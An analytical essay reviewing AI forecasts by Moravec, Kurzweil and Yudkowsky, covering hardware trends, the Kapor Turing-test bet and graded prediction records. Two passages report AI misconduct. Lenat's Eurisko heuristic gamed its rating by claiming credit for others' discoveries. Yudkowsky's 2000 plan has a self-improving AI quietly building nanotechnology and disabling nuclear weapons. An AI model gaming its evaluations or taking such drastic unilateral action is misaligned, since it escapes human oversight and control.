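In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected intelligence to come through robots. He argued that building machines that see and move would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems, because most of the brain evolved for that work. Animals could move around long before any could reason, and he expected robots to develop in the same order, but about ten million times faster. He predicted dates for four generations of robots in 1991, and gave each generation a computing speed in articles from 1999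 and 2000.

| Generation | Dates given in 1991 | MIPS | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, like a lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, by following a program rigidly |
| Second, like a mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | Learn from rewards and penalties on the job |
| Third, like a monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world before acting |
| Fourth, like a human | 2030–2040 | 100 million | Reason abstractly about what it sees and does |

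Moravec's first generation of robots did not arrive by either date he gave. In 1988 he expected a general-purpose home robot within ten years. In 1999 he moved the date to about 2010, for a machine as big as a person that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No such robot was on the market in 2010, and as of December 2026 people still do most of their own chores.

He was closer with machines that do one job. In 1999 he thought the first consumer product would probably be a small robot vacuum cleaner, low enough to fit under furniture, that learned its way around a home and returned to a dock to recharge. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, though vacuum cleaners that map the home took more than a decade to become common. *Rise of the Robots*, the later version of his article in Scientific American, adds that several driverless cars completed a 132-mile desert course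 in 2005 and that others drove for half a day in city traffic in 2007. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

Moravec expected sales of robot vacuum cleaners to pay for machines with arms, then for larger and more capable ones, and eventually for a universal robot. The vacuum cleaners sold by the million, but they don't need hands, so their success did not solve the problem of grasping objects.

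The learning methods Moravec predicted for his second and third generations of robots did arrive. Engineers now routinely train robots with numerical rewards and let them practice in simulation before they operate in the real world. In 1998 Moravec also predicted that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, would process large sets of examples, and that the company would copy the result into every robot it sold. Developers of robots and language models now work in much this way.

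Robots trained in this way can walk over rough ground and sort parts, but chores also require reliability. Moravec had learned from early customers that a commercial robot must work for at least six months without a serious mistake, and that buyers returned robots that worked for a month and then got stuck in a corner. A robot that packs a hundred parts a day and gets 99% of them right would fail about once a day, although dropping a part is less serious than falling down the stairs.

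Moravec expected robots that could do simple chores in 2010. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens with an imagined care home in 2036, where humanoids make beds, collect laundry and carry coffee to the residents. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but even if it came true on schedule, robots with these abilities would be 26 years later than Moravec expected.

The abilities have also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. His example of third-generation intelligence was a robot that could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. A language model can now easily give that sort of explanation, but a robot that can reliably set the table in an unfamiliar house is much harder to build. Gwern asks whether the success of AI without a body invalidates Moravec's belief in the robotic route. That success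 counts heavily against his claim that robotics would be the fastest way to human-level AI.

Moravec's 1998 comparison of advancing computers to a rising flood has been a better guide to the state of AI in 2026 than his four generations of robots. The flood rises over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This matches his earlier observation, now called Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easy for computers while perception and movement are hard. AI has advanced from the lowlands to the peaks in about the order he described, except that chatbots have done better at social interaction than the comparison suggests.

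### From hardware to intelligence

Moravec's main claim was that AI improves as fast as AI researchers' computers do. Between 1960 and 1990, computing power per dollar grew enormously, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to shrinking budgets. Researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so their machines got cheaper but no faster. On this account, AI had stayed at the level of an insect for thirty years, and its slow progress was little evidence of how fast it would improve once researchers' computers sped up.

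Hanson replied that if computing power per researcher determines the rate of progress, the field should fire nearly everyone and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with an example in which 1,000 researchers each use a computer that doubles in power every year, and human-level AI arrives in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the power of the others' computers saves one year, provided that 500 people can make the same discoveries in 19 years that 1,000 would have made in 20. With only ten researchers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error. He had conceded that discoveries matter too, and that they depend partly on how many people are looking.

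Hanson's second objection was that Moravec had chosen favorable examples. Chess, vision and speech recognition had improved as computers got faster, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing power. They worked on problems where they thought they lacked knowledge, and faster machines would not obviously help with that. Moravec answered that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He expected robots to gather that knowledge through experience. Language models instead got much of it from text that people had put on the internet.

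Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in 2021. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he observed, and nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts. That prediction sounds silly because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computing in very different ways, which is less obvious only because nobody knows the algorithms of the brain or of the first human-level AI. The amounts of computing each requires are unknown and have no particular reason to be equal, so the brain's speed is of very little use in predicting when AI will arrive.

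Moravec had accepted part of this long before. In his 2000 article *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that more abstract programs might need far less computing than the brain does, but thought they would be harder to devise. The brain figure is then an estimate of the computing that one known solution needs, and another program could need less or more depending on how well it is designed.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in defense of a newer forecast that also used the brain as a reference point. He said such estimates are more useful for putting bounds on when AI will arrive than for picking a year. Other defenders of Moravec have argued that trained neural networks resemble brains more than Yudkowsky expected, which would make the comparison less arbitrary. I think Karnofsky's reply is sound, but it defends Moravec's forecasts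 less than it may seem to, because Moravec named decades. A bound also needs a separate argument that the required software will be found by the time the hardware is plentiful.

The history of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, supports Moravec against McCarthy. The basic training method was well known by the late 1980s, but it produced its most striking results only after 2010, on much faster hardware. Since then, developers have made language models more capable largely by using more computing power to train them. Computing power therefore has a link to intelligence that wattage lacks, which weakens Yudkowsky's comparison of the two. But this history doesn't show that 10¹⁴ operations a second is a special threshold.

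Moravec also measured the wrong quantity. He asked how fast a computer must be to run a mind, but training one has taken more computation. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. A machine with Moravec's brain-equivalent speed of 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about a century to do that, so the $1,000 computer he forecast could not have trained even this early model in a useful time.

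The same fact refutes his argument about price. A company that has trained a model once can run copies of it for millions of customers, which easily justifies spending much more than $20 million. In 1998 Moravec dismissed the idea of using a supercomputer at that price to imitate one person. The same paper described this kind of copying, but he did not apply it to the supercomputer. He came closer in his reply to Hanson, where he suggested that Microsoft or another company might choose to give its researchers far more computing power. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built one of the world's largest supercomputers for OpenAI.

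Moravec forecast the hardware correctly but did not foresee the software that would use it. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" that produce simple demonstrations and then bog down on real problems, and in 1998 he thought more specialized ways of learning were much better for robots. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he said in an interview that year that AI was broadly on the track he had predicted and would not take much longer. But he had expected engineers to write advanced AI as a set of modules with chosen functions, and he was surprised that neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, so quickly became able to pass a Turing test.

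In 1999 Moravec said he would be proved wrong about computing itself if some skills still "elude implementation in robots" after robots have enough computing power to match the whole brain. Robots are now beginning to have that much. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a $3,499 computer for robots that it rates at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twenty times Moravec's figure for the brain, although these are operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. A robot that carries one still can't use its hands as well as a child. That gap may close quickly, as several others have, and Moravec's date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities is 2040. If robots are still clumsy then, with hardware far beyond the brain's by any conversion, a lack of computing power will no longer explain it.

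## Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Like Moravec, Kurzweil based his forecasts on the falling price of computing, but he thought the fall was speeding up. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. Neither date has arrived, but volunteers have graded his many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which gives some evidence about how far to trust the longer forecasts.

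### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves faster and faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Any one technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, but he expected a new one to take over each time. To support this, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 had kept growing through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. It doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2000.

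He applied the same idea to progress in general, which he thought was doubling in speed every decade. The first decade of the century would then bring 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240. The whole century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, the figure he gave. But progress in general has no unit, so nobody can check whether the first two decades delivered that much.

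The version for computers is much more definite. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, states it in terms of the computing speed that a dollar buys (V), the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and time (t).

- V = c₁W (speed is proportional to knowledge)
- dW/dt = c₂V (knowledge grows in proportion to speed)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To get a shrinking doubling time, Kurzweil added N, the money spent on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, so its growth is "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

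The model depends heavily on the assumption that twice the knowledge produces new knowledge twice as fast. Suppose spending is constant and new knowledge arrives in proportion to Wᵃ, where W is existing knowledge. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is ½, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, knowledge grows only with the square of time. If a is 2, knowledge reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil considered and rejected this last case because matter and energy are finite. He thought his own assumption was conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. His curve therefore keeps getting steeper but has no break in 2045 or any other year.

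He then fitted a double exponential to the historical data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, (year − 1900)/100 is 1.23, and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 gives 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

| Year | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
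| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The acceleration affects the late dates much more than the early ones. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2026 instead of 2023, and 10²⁶, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together, in 2066 instead of 2049.

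Computing has got cheaper more slowly than the formula predicts. For 2025, the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The $1,999 graphics card of that year, whose price is roughly $1,000 in late-1990s money, performs 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations a second, which is short by a factor of 500. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward assume the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper, so low-precision arithmetic gives a fairer comparison. Nvidia rates the same card at about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which is short by a factor of 15. These shortfalls put the card between three and nine years behind the formula.

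In 2001 he also wrongly predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat silicon chips. Chip makers are still shrinking silicon transistors, and most of the gains for AI have come from running thousands of simple processors side by side.

### Three sets of dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by counting connections, whereas Moravec had scaled up from the retina. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he lowered this to 10¹⁶ for a machine that does the same job as each region of the brain, and gave 10¹⁹ for one that imitates every neuron in detail.

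| | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2001 essay | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed, in calculations a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Supercomputer matches the brain | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 |
| $1,000 computer matches the brain | About 2020 | About 2020 in the text, 2023 in the calculation | About 2020 in the text, 2023 in the appendix |
| Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | No year | 2029 |
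| $1,000 computer matches all human brains | No comparable date | 2049 | 2049 |
| Singularity | No year | No year | 2045 |

The dates moved very little. In 2005 Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power, but a factor of two shifts the date on his curve by less than a year, so the calculated date stayed at 2023. He had presented this as a strength of the method in 2001, writing that even if he had underestimated the brain a thousandfold, the delay would be only about nine years. Kurzweil himself gave both 2020 and 2023, and the review of the 2005 book on Fourmilab, the website of the programmer John Walker, uses the earlier date. The main addition in 2005 was a year for the singularity.

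Kurzweil's date for the supercomputer has passed, and it was wrong, but not by much. The fastest machine reached 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011 and 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013. His date for the $1,000 machine has also passed, and it was wrong by his own estimate of the brain's computing power.

Kurzweil stressed that hardware alone does not pass a Turing test. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. Researchers would first scan dead brains in thin slices and later send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones, which he thought would be possible by about 2030. He did not think they would have to copy every connection. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so he put the brain's initial design at roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word, with the rest coming from experience. In *The Singularity Is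 Near* (2005), he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, which left a few years to build a machine that could pass the test by 2029.

This route has not produced today's AI. By 2025 researchers had mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's whole brain and of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, but developers of language models use neither map. The 2001 essay also mentions the possibility of training large neural networks to understand language and then letting them read. Kurzweil thought computers would be able to read and understand documents on their own in the 2010s, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". That is a good description of how companies train language models. GPT-3, which learned from a large part of the public web, appeared in 2020. The hardware arrived later than he predicted, but *right hardware, wrong route* is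 a little harsh as a verdict on his reasoning, because he had named the right route even though he did not rely on it.

Kurzweil forecast a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" for 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. If $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together, a year's spending buys a billion times as much.

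Kurzweil's own formula, though, gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys that much computing power. In 2045 it buys about a fortieth as much, so a trillion dollars would buy 24 million times humanity's computing power instead of a billion times. Higher spending could close the gap, and four years is a small discrepancy in a forecast made forty years ahead, but it suggests that the year is less precise than it sounds.

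### Quiggin's objection

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, found most of Kurzweil's 2005 book unconvincing. He thought technological progress outside computing had become very slow. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive by post from the United States to Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. In his view, biotechnology had produced nothing recently to compare with penicillin or the Pill, and nanotechnology was mostly hype. He took only the argument from Moore's law seriously. He accepted that computers might well become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, but questioned how this would affect the rest of the economy.

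The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 2, people buy four times as much computing and spend twice as much. With an elasticity of ½, they buy about 1.4 times as much and spend 30% less. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and their spending stays the same.

When the price of computing falls a thousandfold, spending on it doubles if the elasticity is 1.1, rises a thousandfold if it is 2, and falls to about a thirtieth if it is ½. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and almost irrelevant to growth, which then depends on the slow sectors. If it is well above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows at the speed of Moore's law. Quiggin pointed to communications, where he thought progress had jumped from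 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990 as signals went digital.

Economists call this a knife-edge, because steady growth of around 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. Quiggin judged from the record that it was slightly above 1. He suggested this may be because many problems are like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes several times more computing than the last. Language models have behaved somewhat like this, since developers have had to multiply the computing used in training for each further reduction in a model's errors. Quiggin concluded that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but he did not rule out explosive growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

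Quiggin republished the review twice in the autumn of 2026. The October version, *The Singularity has been postponed*, had the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison does not fit Kurzweil very well, because his date for human-level AI was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now. In November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to the AI boom, asking whether demand would grow fast enough, as AI gets cheaper, to repay the companies building data centers. He expects most of that investment to be lost if AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged. He found this outcome "a bit more plausible" than a takeover of the economy by superintelligent agents, but thought nobody could be sure.

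Tyler Emerson, who then ran the Singularity Institute, answered the 2005 review in its comments. He pointed out that the trend had already survived four changes of technology, and that known physics allows a one-kilogram computer to perform about 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects Moore's law to end soon, but Quiggin's main argument does not depend on the trend ending.

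A better reply is that the elasticity depends on what computers can do. A person who uses a computer for letters and accounts has little use for one that is a thousand times faster. But if computers can do jobs that people are now paid to do, employers could spend on computers some of what they now spend on wages, which make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. The elasticity could then rise well above 1 just as AI approaches human level. Quiggin more or less grants this when he writes that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became real. His objection therefore gives no independent reason to think they won't.

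The objection also threatens Kurzweil's 2045 date much more than his 2029 date. One machine can pass a Turing test in 2029 without any change in economic growth, but the route to 2045 needs spending on computing to keep growing exponentially, as N does in the model. If spending levelled off, the doubling time would stop shrinking. With the doubling time fixed at the formula's 11 months for 2023, the 2049 date would move only to about 2053. But if the elasticity is below 1, spending falls as computing gets cheaper. In the model, halving spending would double the doubling time to 22 months and move the 2049 date to about 2084.

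### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and life experience, and that a machine without them would fail the test.

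*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral member picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The foils must be strangers to the judges, and neither judges nor foils may use machine intelligence. All the candidates may lie about their lives.

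The machine has to meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils. For example, if the judges rank the machine 3, 2 and 4, its median is 3, and if the foils have medians of 4, 2 and 1, the machine meets the second condition because it beats two of them.

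That condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the judges could not tell the machine from a person, their rankings would be random, and the machine would meet the condition only somewhat more than half the time. Even a perfect imitator could therefore easily fail a single trial. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the machine must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

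Language models have already passed easier tests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported the best-known result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

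| | The bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Human competitors | Three | One |
| Pass mark | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three people | Be picked as the human at least as often as the real person |

Jones and Bergen's test is close to the one Alan Turing described in 1950, when he predicted how well computers would do after five minutes of questioning. But five minutes allows only a few exchanges, and many judges use them for small talk. In two hours, a well-prepared judge can return to an earlier answer to look for contradictions, teach the candidate a new game, or ask for details of a childhood the program has invented. The machine must also hide abilities that would give it away, such as translating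 Finnish, proving a theorem and typing a flawless page in four seconds.

Kurzweil could lose the bet even if machines are intelligent enough to win it for him. AI companies train their models to be honest about being AI, so the best ones might refuse to pose as human or do it badly. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the rules require, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose under the bet's exact terms. Kapor could still concede if he decided that machines were clearly intelligent enough. The commenter may be too confident, as GPT-4.5 needed only an instruction to pose as human. But somebody still has to supply a capable model that will keep up the pretence through six hours of interviews in every trial.

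Forecasters disagree about the outcome. In late October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030, on a question by Matthew Barnett (2020). A month later, Manifold's traders, who use play money, put the chance at 55% on a question with the same wording and 52% on a similar one, according to the related questions listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* In July 2025 they had given Kurzweil a 60% chance of being declared the winner, in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Metaculus's median date for the first AI to pass any long, adversarial Turing test with informed judges was May 2029, only months before the deadline. All these figures predate the advances of 2026, which should have raised Kurzweil's chances, but it is still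 doubtful whether anyone will enter a suitable model.

### How his predictions for 2009 and 2019 did

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains lists of predictions about life in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized a test of the 2009 list in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the list into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine volunteers worked with him directly, and a second group took part through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. Another 34 people later graded 105 statements about 2019 in the same way.

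| | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine direct volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | About 24% | About 65% |
| 2009, Kurzweil's own count | 86% (127 of 147) | |

In a count he published in 2010, Kurzweil classed 115 of his 147 predictions as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, an article on his press site, repeats that figure. An earlier count of his was higher, at 102 of 108.

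Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently, but that can't explain much of the gap between their scores. If a passage predicts a device and describes three uses for it, and the device never appears, Kurzweil might count one mistake and Armstrong four. Armstrong's score of 42% means that about 72 of his 172 statements were true. Even if all 25 of his extra statements were misses that Kurzweil had merged with others, removing them would raise the score only to 72 out of 147, or 49%.

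Most of the gap must therefore come from how people judged the same words. A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil used "typical" for things that were only unsurprising, and "common" for things that somebody could buy at all. Kurzweil also seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers. The volunteers may have been too harsh, since some probably didn't know about products that already existed. Armstrong himself had graded ten random statements and found five at least partly true, a higher share than either group found, but none of the independent graders came near 86%. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also compares Kurzweil's score with much lower outside estimates.

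It is less clear what would count as a good score. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But some of the statements were easy to get right. Kurzweil wrongly predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but he also predicted that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was correct and unsurprising. Many statements were also linked. Someone who expects faster chips can make separate predictions for laptops, phones and supercomputers, and will probably be right or wrong about all three.

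The graders were unanimous on only five statements for 2019, and marked them all false. These concerned virtual reality or artificial touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images sent straight to the eyes and a fully convincing sense of touch at a distance. Predictions about new materials and about computers in clothing and jewelry also did badly. Kurzweil did better on society and software. The graders gave one of their best marks to his forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue. Another commenter on Armstrong's post wrote in 2020 that speech recognition, translation apps and live captions had become good enough only in the previous few years, just in time for the deadline.

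Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true late, and others were wrong in a way that more time won't fix. He expected computers to understand speech by 2009, and phones could do it well a decade later. Chips made from carbon nanotubes had still not replaced silicon by 2026. He was right to expect driverless cars, but they carry their own sensors and use ordinary roads instead of the intelligent roads he predicted. He also expected most teaching to happen at a distance by 2019, and for a while in 2020 it did, because of a pandemic.

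Readers of the results proposed that the late predictions might follow one of two simple rules. Either everything arrives about ten years after Kurzweil's date, or progress runs at half the speed he expected. A prediction made in 1999 for 2029 would come true in 2039 under the first rule and in 2059 under the second. Language models already seem too capable for the second rule to hold for AI. However, the graders found that his dates for hardware and gadgets were too early far more often than too late, so his record gives no reason to assume that 2029 is cautious.

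### Where the two dates stand

Both dates are still open in December 2026. Kurzweil restated them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and they remain his dates.

Kurzweil has made claims of very different strength about 2029. The weakest is the bet, which he could win with a machine that communicates only by text. *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes him as claiming that an AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". AI now outperforms experts at a growing number of intellectual tasks, and he could well be right about most such tasks by 2029. But taken literally, the claim also covers physical work such as plumbing and nursing, where robots are much further behind. He could therefore win the bet even if the stronger claim turns out to be false. He could also lose it because the machine was too honest to pass as human, even if AI could by then do nearly everything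 people can.

The arithmetic behind the date of 2045 holds up less well. If the price of computing halves every two years from 2025, which is faster than graphics cards have recently managed at ordinary precision, $1,000 in 2045 would buy a thousand times more than the best card of 2025. Even on the generous 4-bit measure, a trillion dollars would buy about 34 times the computing power of all human brains, whereas Kurzweil forecast a billion times. He now describes the singularity as expanding people's intelligence by a factor of millions, a looser threshold than the one he set in 2005. To reach the original threshold by 2045, computing would have to get cheaper far faster than it does today. Kurzweil expects this to happen once machines start to redesign themselves, so his date now depends much more on AI improving its own hardware than on the trend he extrapolated.

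## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI by 2010

Yudkowsky proposed to build a machine that redesigns itself, the kind of machine on which Kurzweil's date for the singularity now depends. On January 1, 2000, when he was 20, he made *The Plan to Singularity* public. He wrote in the announcement, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." That July, he founded the Singularity Institute with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins.

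The 2010 date was a target, but Yudkowsky also made ordinary forecasts in those years, and people still argue about what their failure shows.

### From a programming language to transcendence

Yudkowsky worked backward. In 1998 he had published a design for a seed AI, which he called Elisson, and he then looked for a path to it from something that programmers could start on at once. He ended up with fourteen stages, in which a programming language called Flare and an AI system called Aicore gradually merge. The main steps were these:

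1. Programmers create Flare, which stores programs, data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format that labels each part of a document. Any program could then attach notes to any piece of another program.
2. A first version of Aicore reasons in a simple way about whatever subject its users describe to it. They write a module for cash-flow analysis, for example, and Aicore supplies general skills such as planning and prediction.
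3. Aicore becomes a programmer's tool that finds bugs and makes software cheaper to write. Companies adopt it to save money, an industry grows up around it, and copies of the AI share what they learn through a worldwide pool.
4. The AI learns to translate between Flare, other languages and machine code, the raw instructions that a processor carries out. A program that turns a programmer's text into machine code is a compiler, and this one could optimize itself, because it could read its own code in the computer's memory.
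5. Aicore rewrites more and more of itself. Yudkowsky expected superb optimization at this stage, but he doubted that the AI would have the "fundamental spark of creativity" it needed to do science.
6. The researchers turn Aicore into Elisson. They explain every part of the design to the AI, including the reasons behind it, and give it the goal of thinking better.
7. Elisson redesigns itself until it far surpasses people, which Yudkowsky called transcendence.

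He expected the last step to be quick. He argued that modern humans program better than Neanderthals would have, so a self-modifying AI should become much better at programming just as it approached the human level, and was unlikely to stop there. The institute would quietly spend perhaps two million dollars to rent a supercomputer for a few days, and would keep a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesizer in its basement. The AI would use this equipment to develop molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, in about two days. Its tiny machines would then disable the world's nuclear weapons.

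Yudkowsky's schedule ran for ten years. He guessed that a version of Flare good enough for AI work would take one to two years, that Aicore would "do something cool" after two or three, and that businesses could use it a year later. He therefore expected few users in the first four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. He thought the rest of the work should be possible in another six years.

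But he had estimated only two of the fourteen stages, and he thought scheduling the other twelve, which made up nearly all of the work, in advance was pointless. The six years were simply the time left before 2010.

### Source code and the example of Eurisko

Yudkowsky began with programming tools because he thought source code was the "natural domain" of AI. People can take in a picture at a glance because part of the brain specializes in vision. They have no such part for programs, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place each dot separately. He thought an AI could have one, a "codic cortex". It might let the AI notice that a loop never ends, understand that the loop should stop at the last customer on a list, and write the missing line.

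The choice had two practical advantages. An AI is a program, so one that understands programs is on the way to understanding itself. Businesses would also pay for such an AI. By Yudkowsky's figures, information technology made up half of US capital spending, and a tool that cut the cost of software could attract enough money to build an industry.

This part of the plan has held up best. Programming was among the first kinds of skilled work that language models did well, companies pay a great deal for it, and AI developers use the models to help build new ones. The verdict on the method, however, is *wrong route*. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the AI's perceptions of code by hand, as a large collection of small functions, but language models learned from huge amounts of code that people had written for other purposes.

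His model was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko tried out heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", on a problem and kept the ones that helped. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply them to one another and improve its own methods. In 1981 Lenat used it to design an unconventional fleet that won a national tournament of a space-war game. It also found new chip circuit designs.

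Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. He thought it was the only program whose designer had tried to build a whole mind, and found this "oddly comforting". If the only real attempt had gone fairly well, the field's many disappointments were weak evidence about his own chances.

Eurisko is also evidence against the plan. Lenat regularly went through its results and discarded the bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning the tournament. One heuristic earned a high rating by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement, which Yudkowsky later compared to a nuclear chain reaction that dies out. In the mid-1980s Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

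He had noticed this danger. He worried that the AIs in the worldwide pool might make all their easy discoveries in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen, but the plan contains no argument against this possibility.

### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he expected nanotechnology by then. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized this idea of molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky feared that armies would use them in a war that could kill everyone. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that helped prevent nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He saw a superintelligence as the solution because it could take control of the technology before anyone used it to destroy the world.

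To see which technology would come first, he estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others intervened:

- nanotechnology in 2010 or earlier
- AI in 2020
- uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040

AI was ten years behind, so the institute would have to bring it forward by at least a decade. He considered this plausible because AI was relatively easy to invest in and to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind, and he thought nobody could close that gap.

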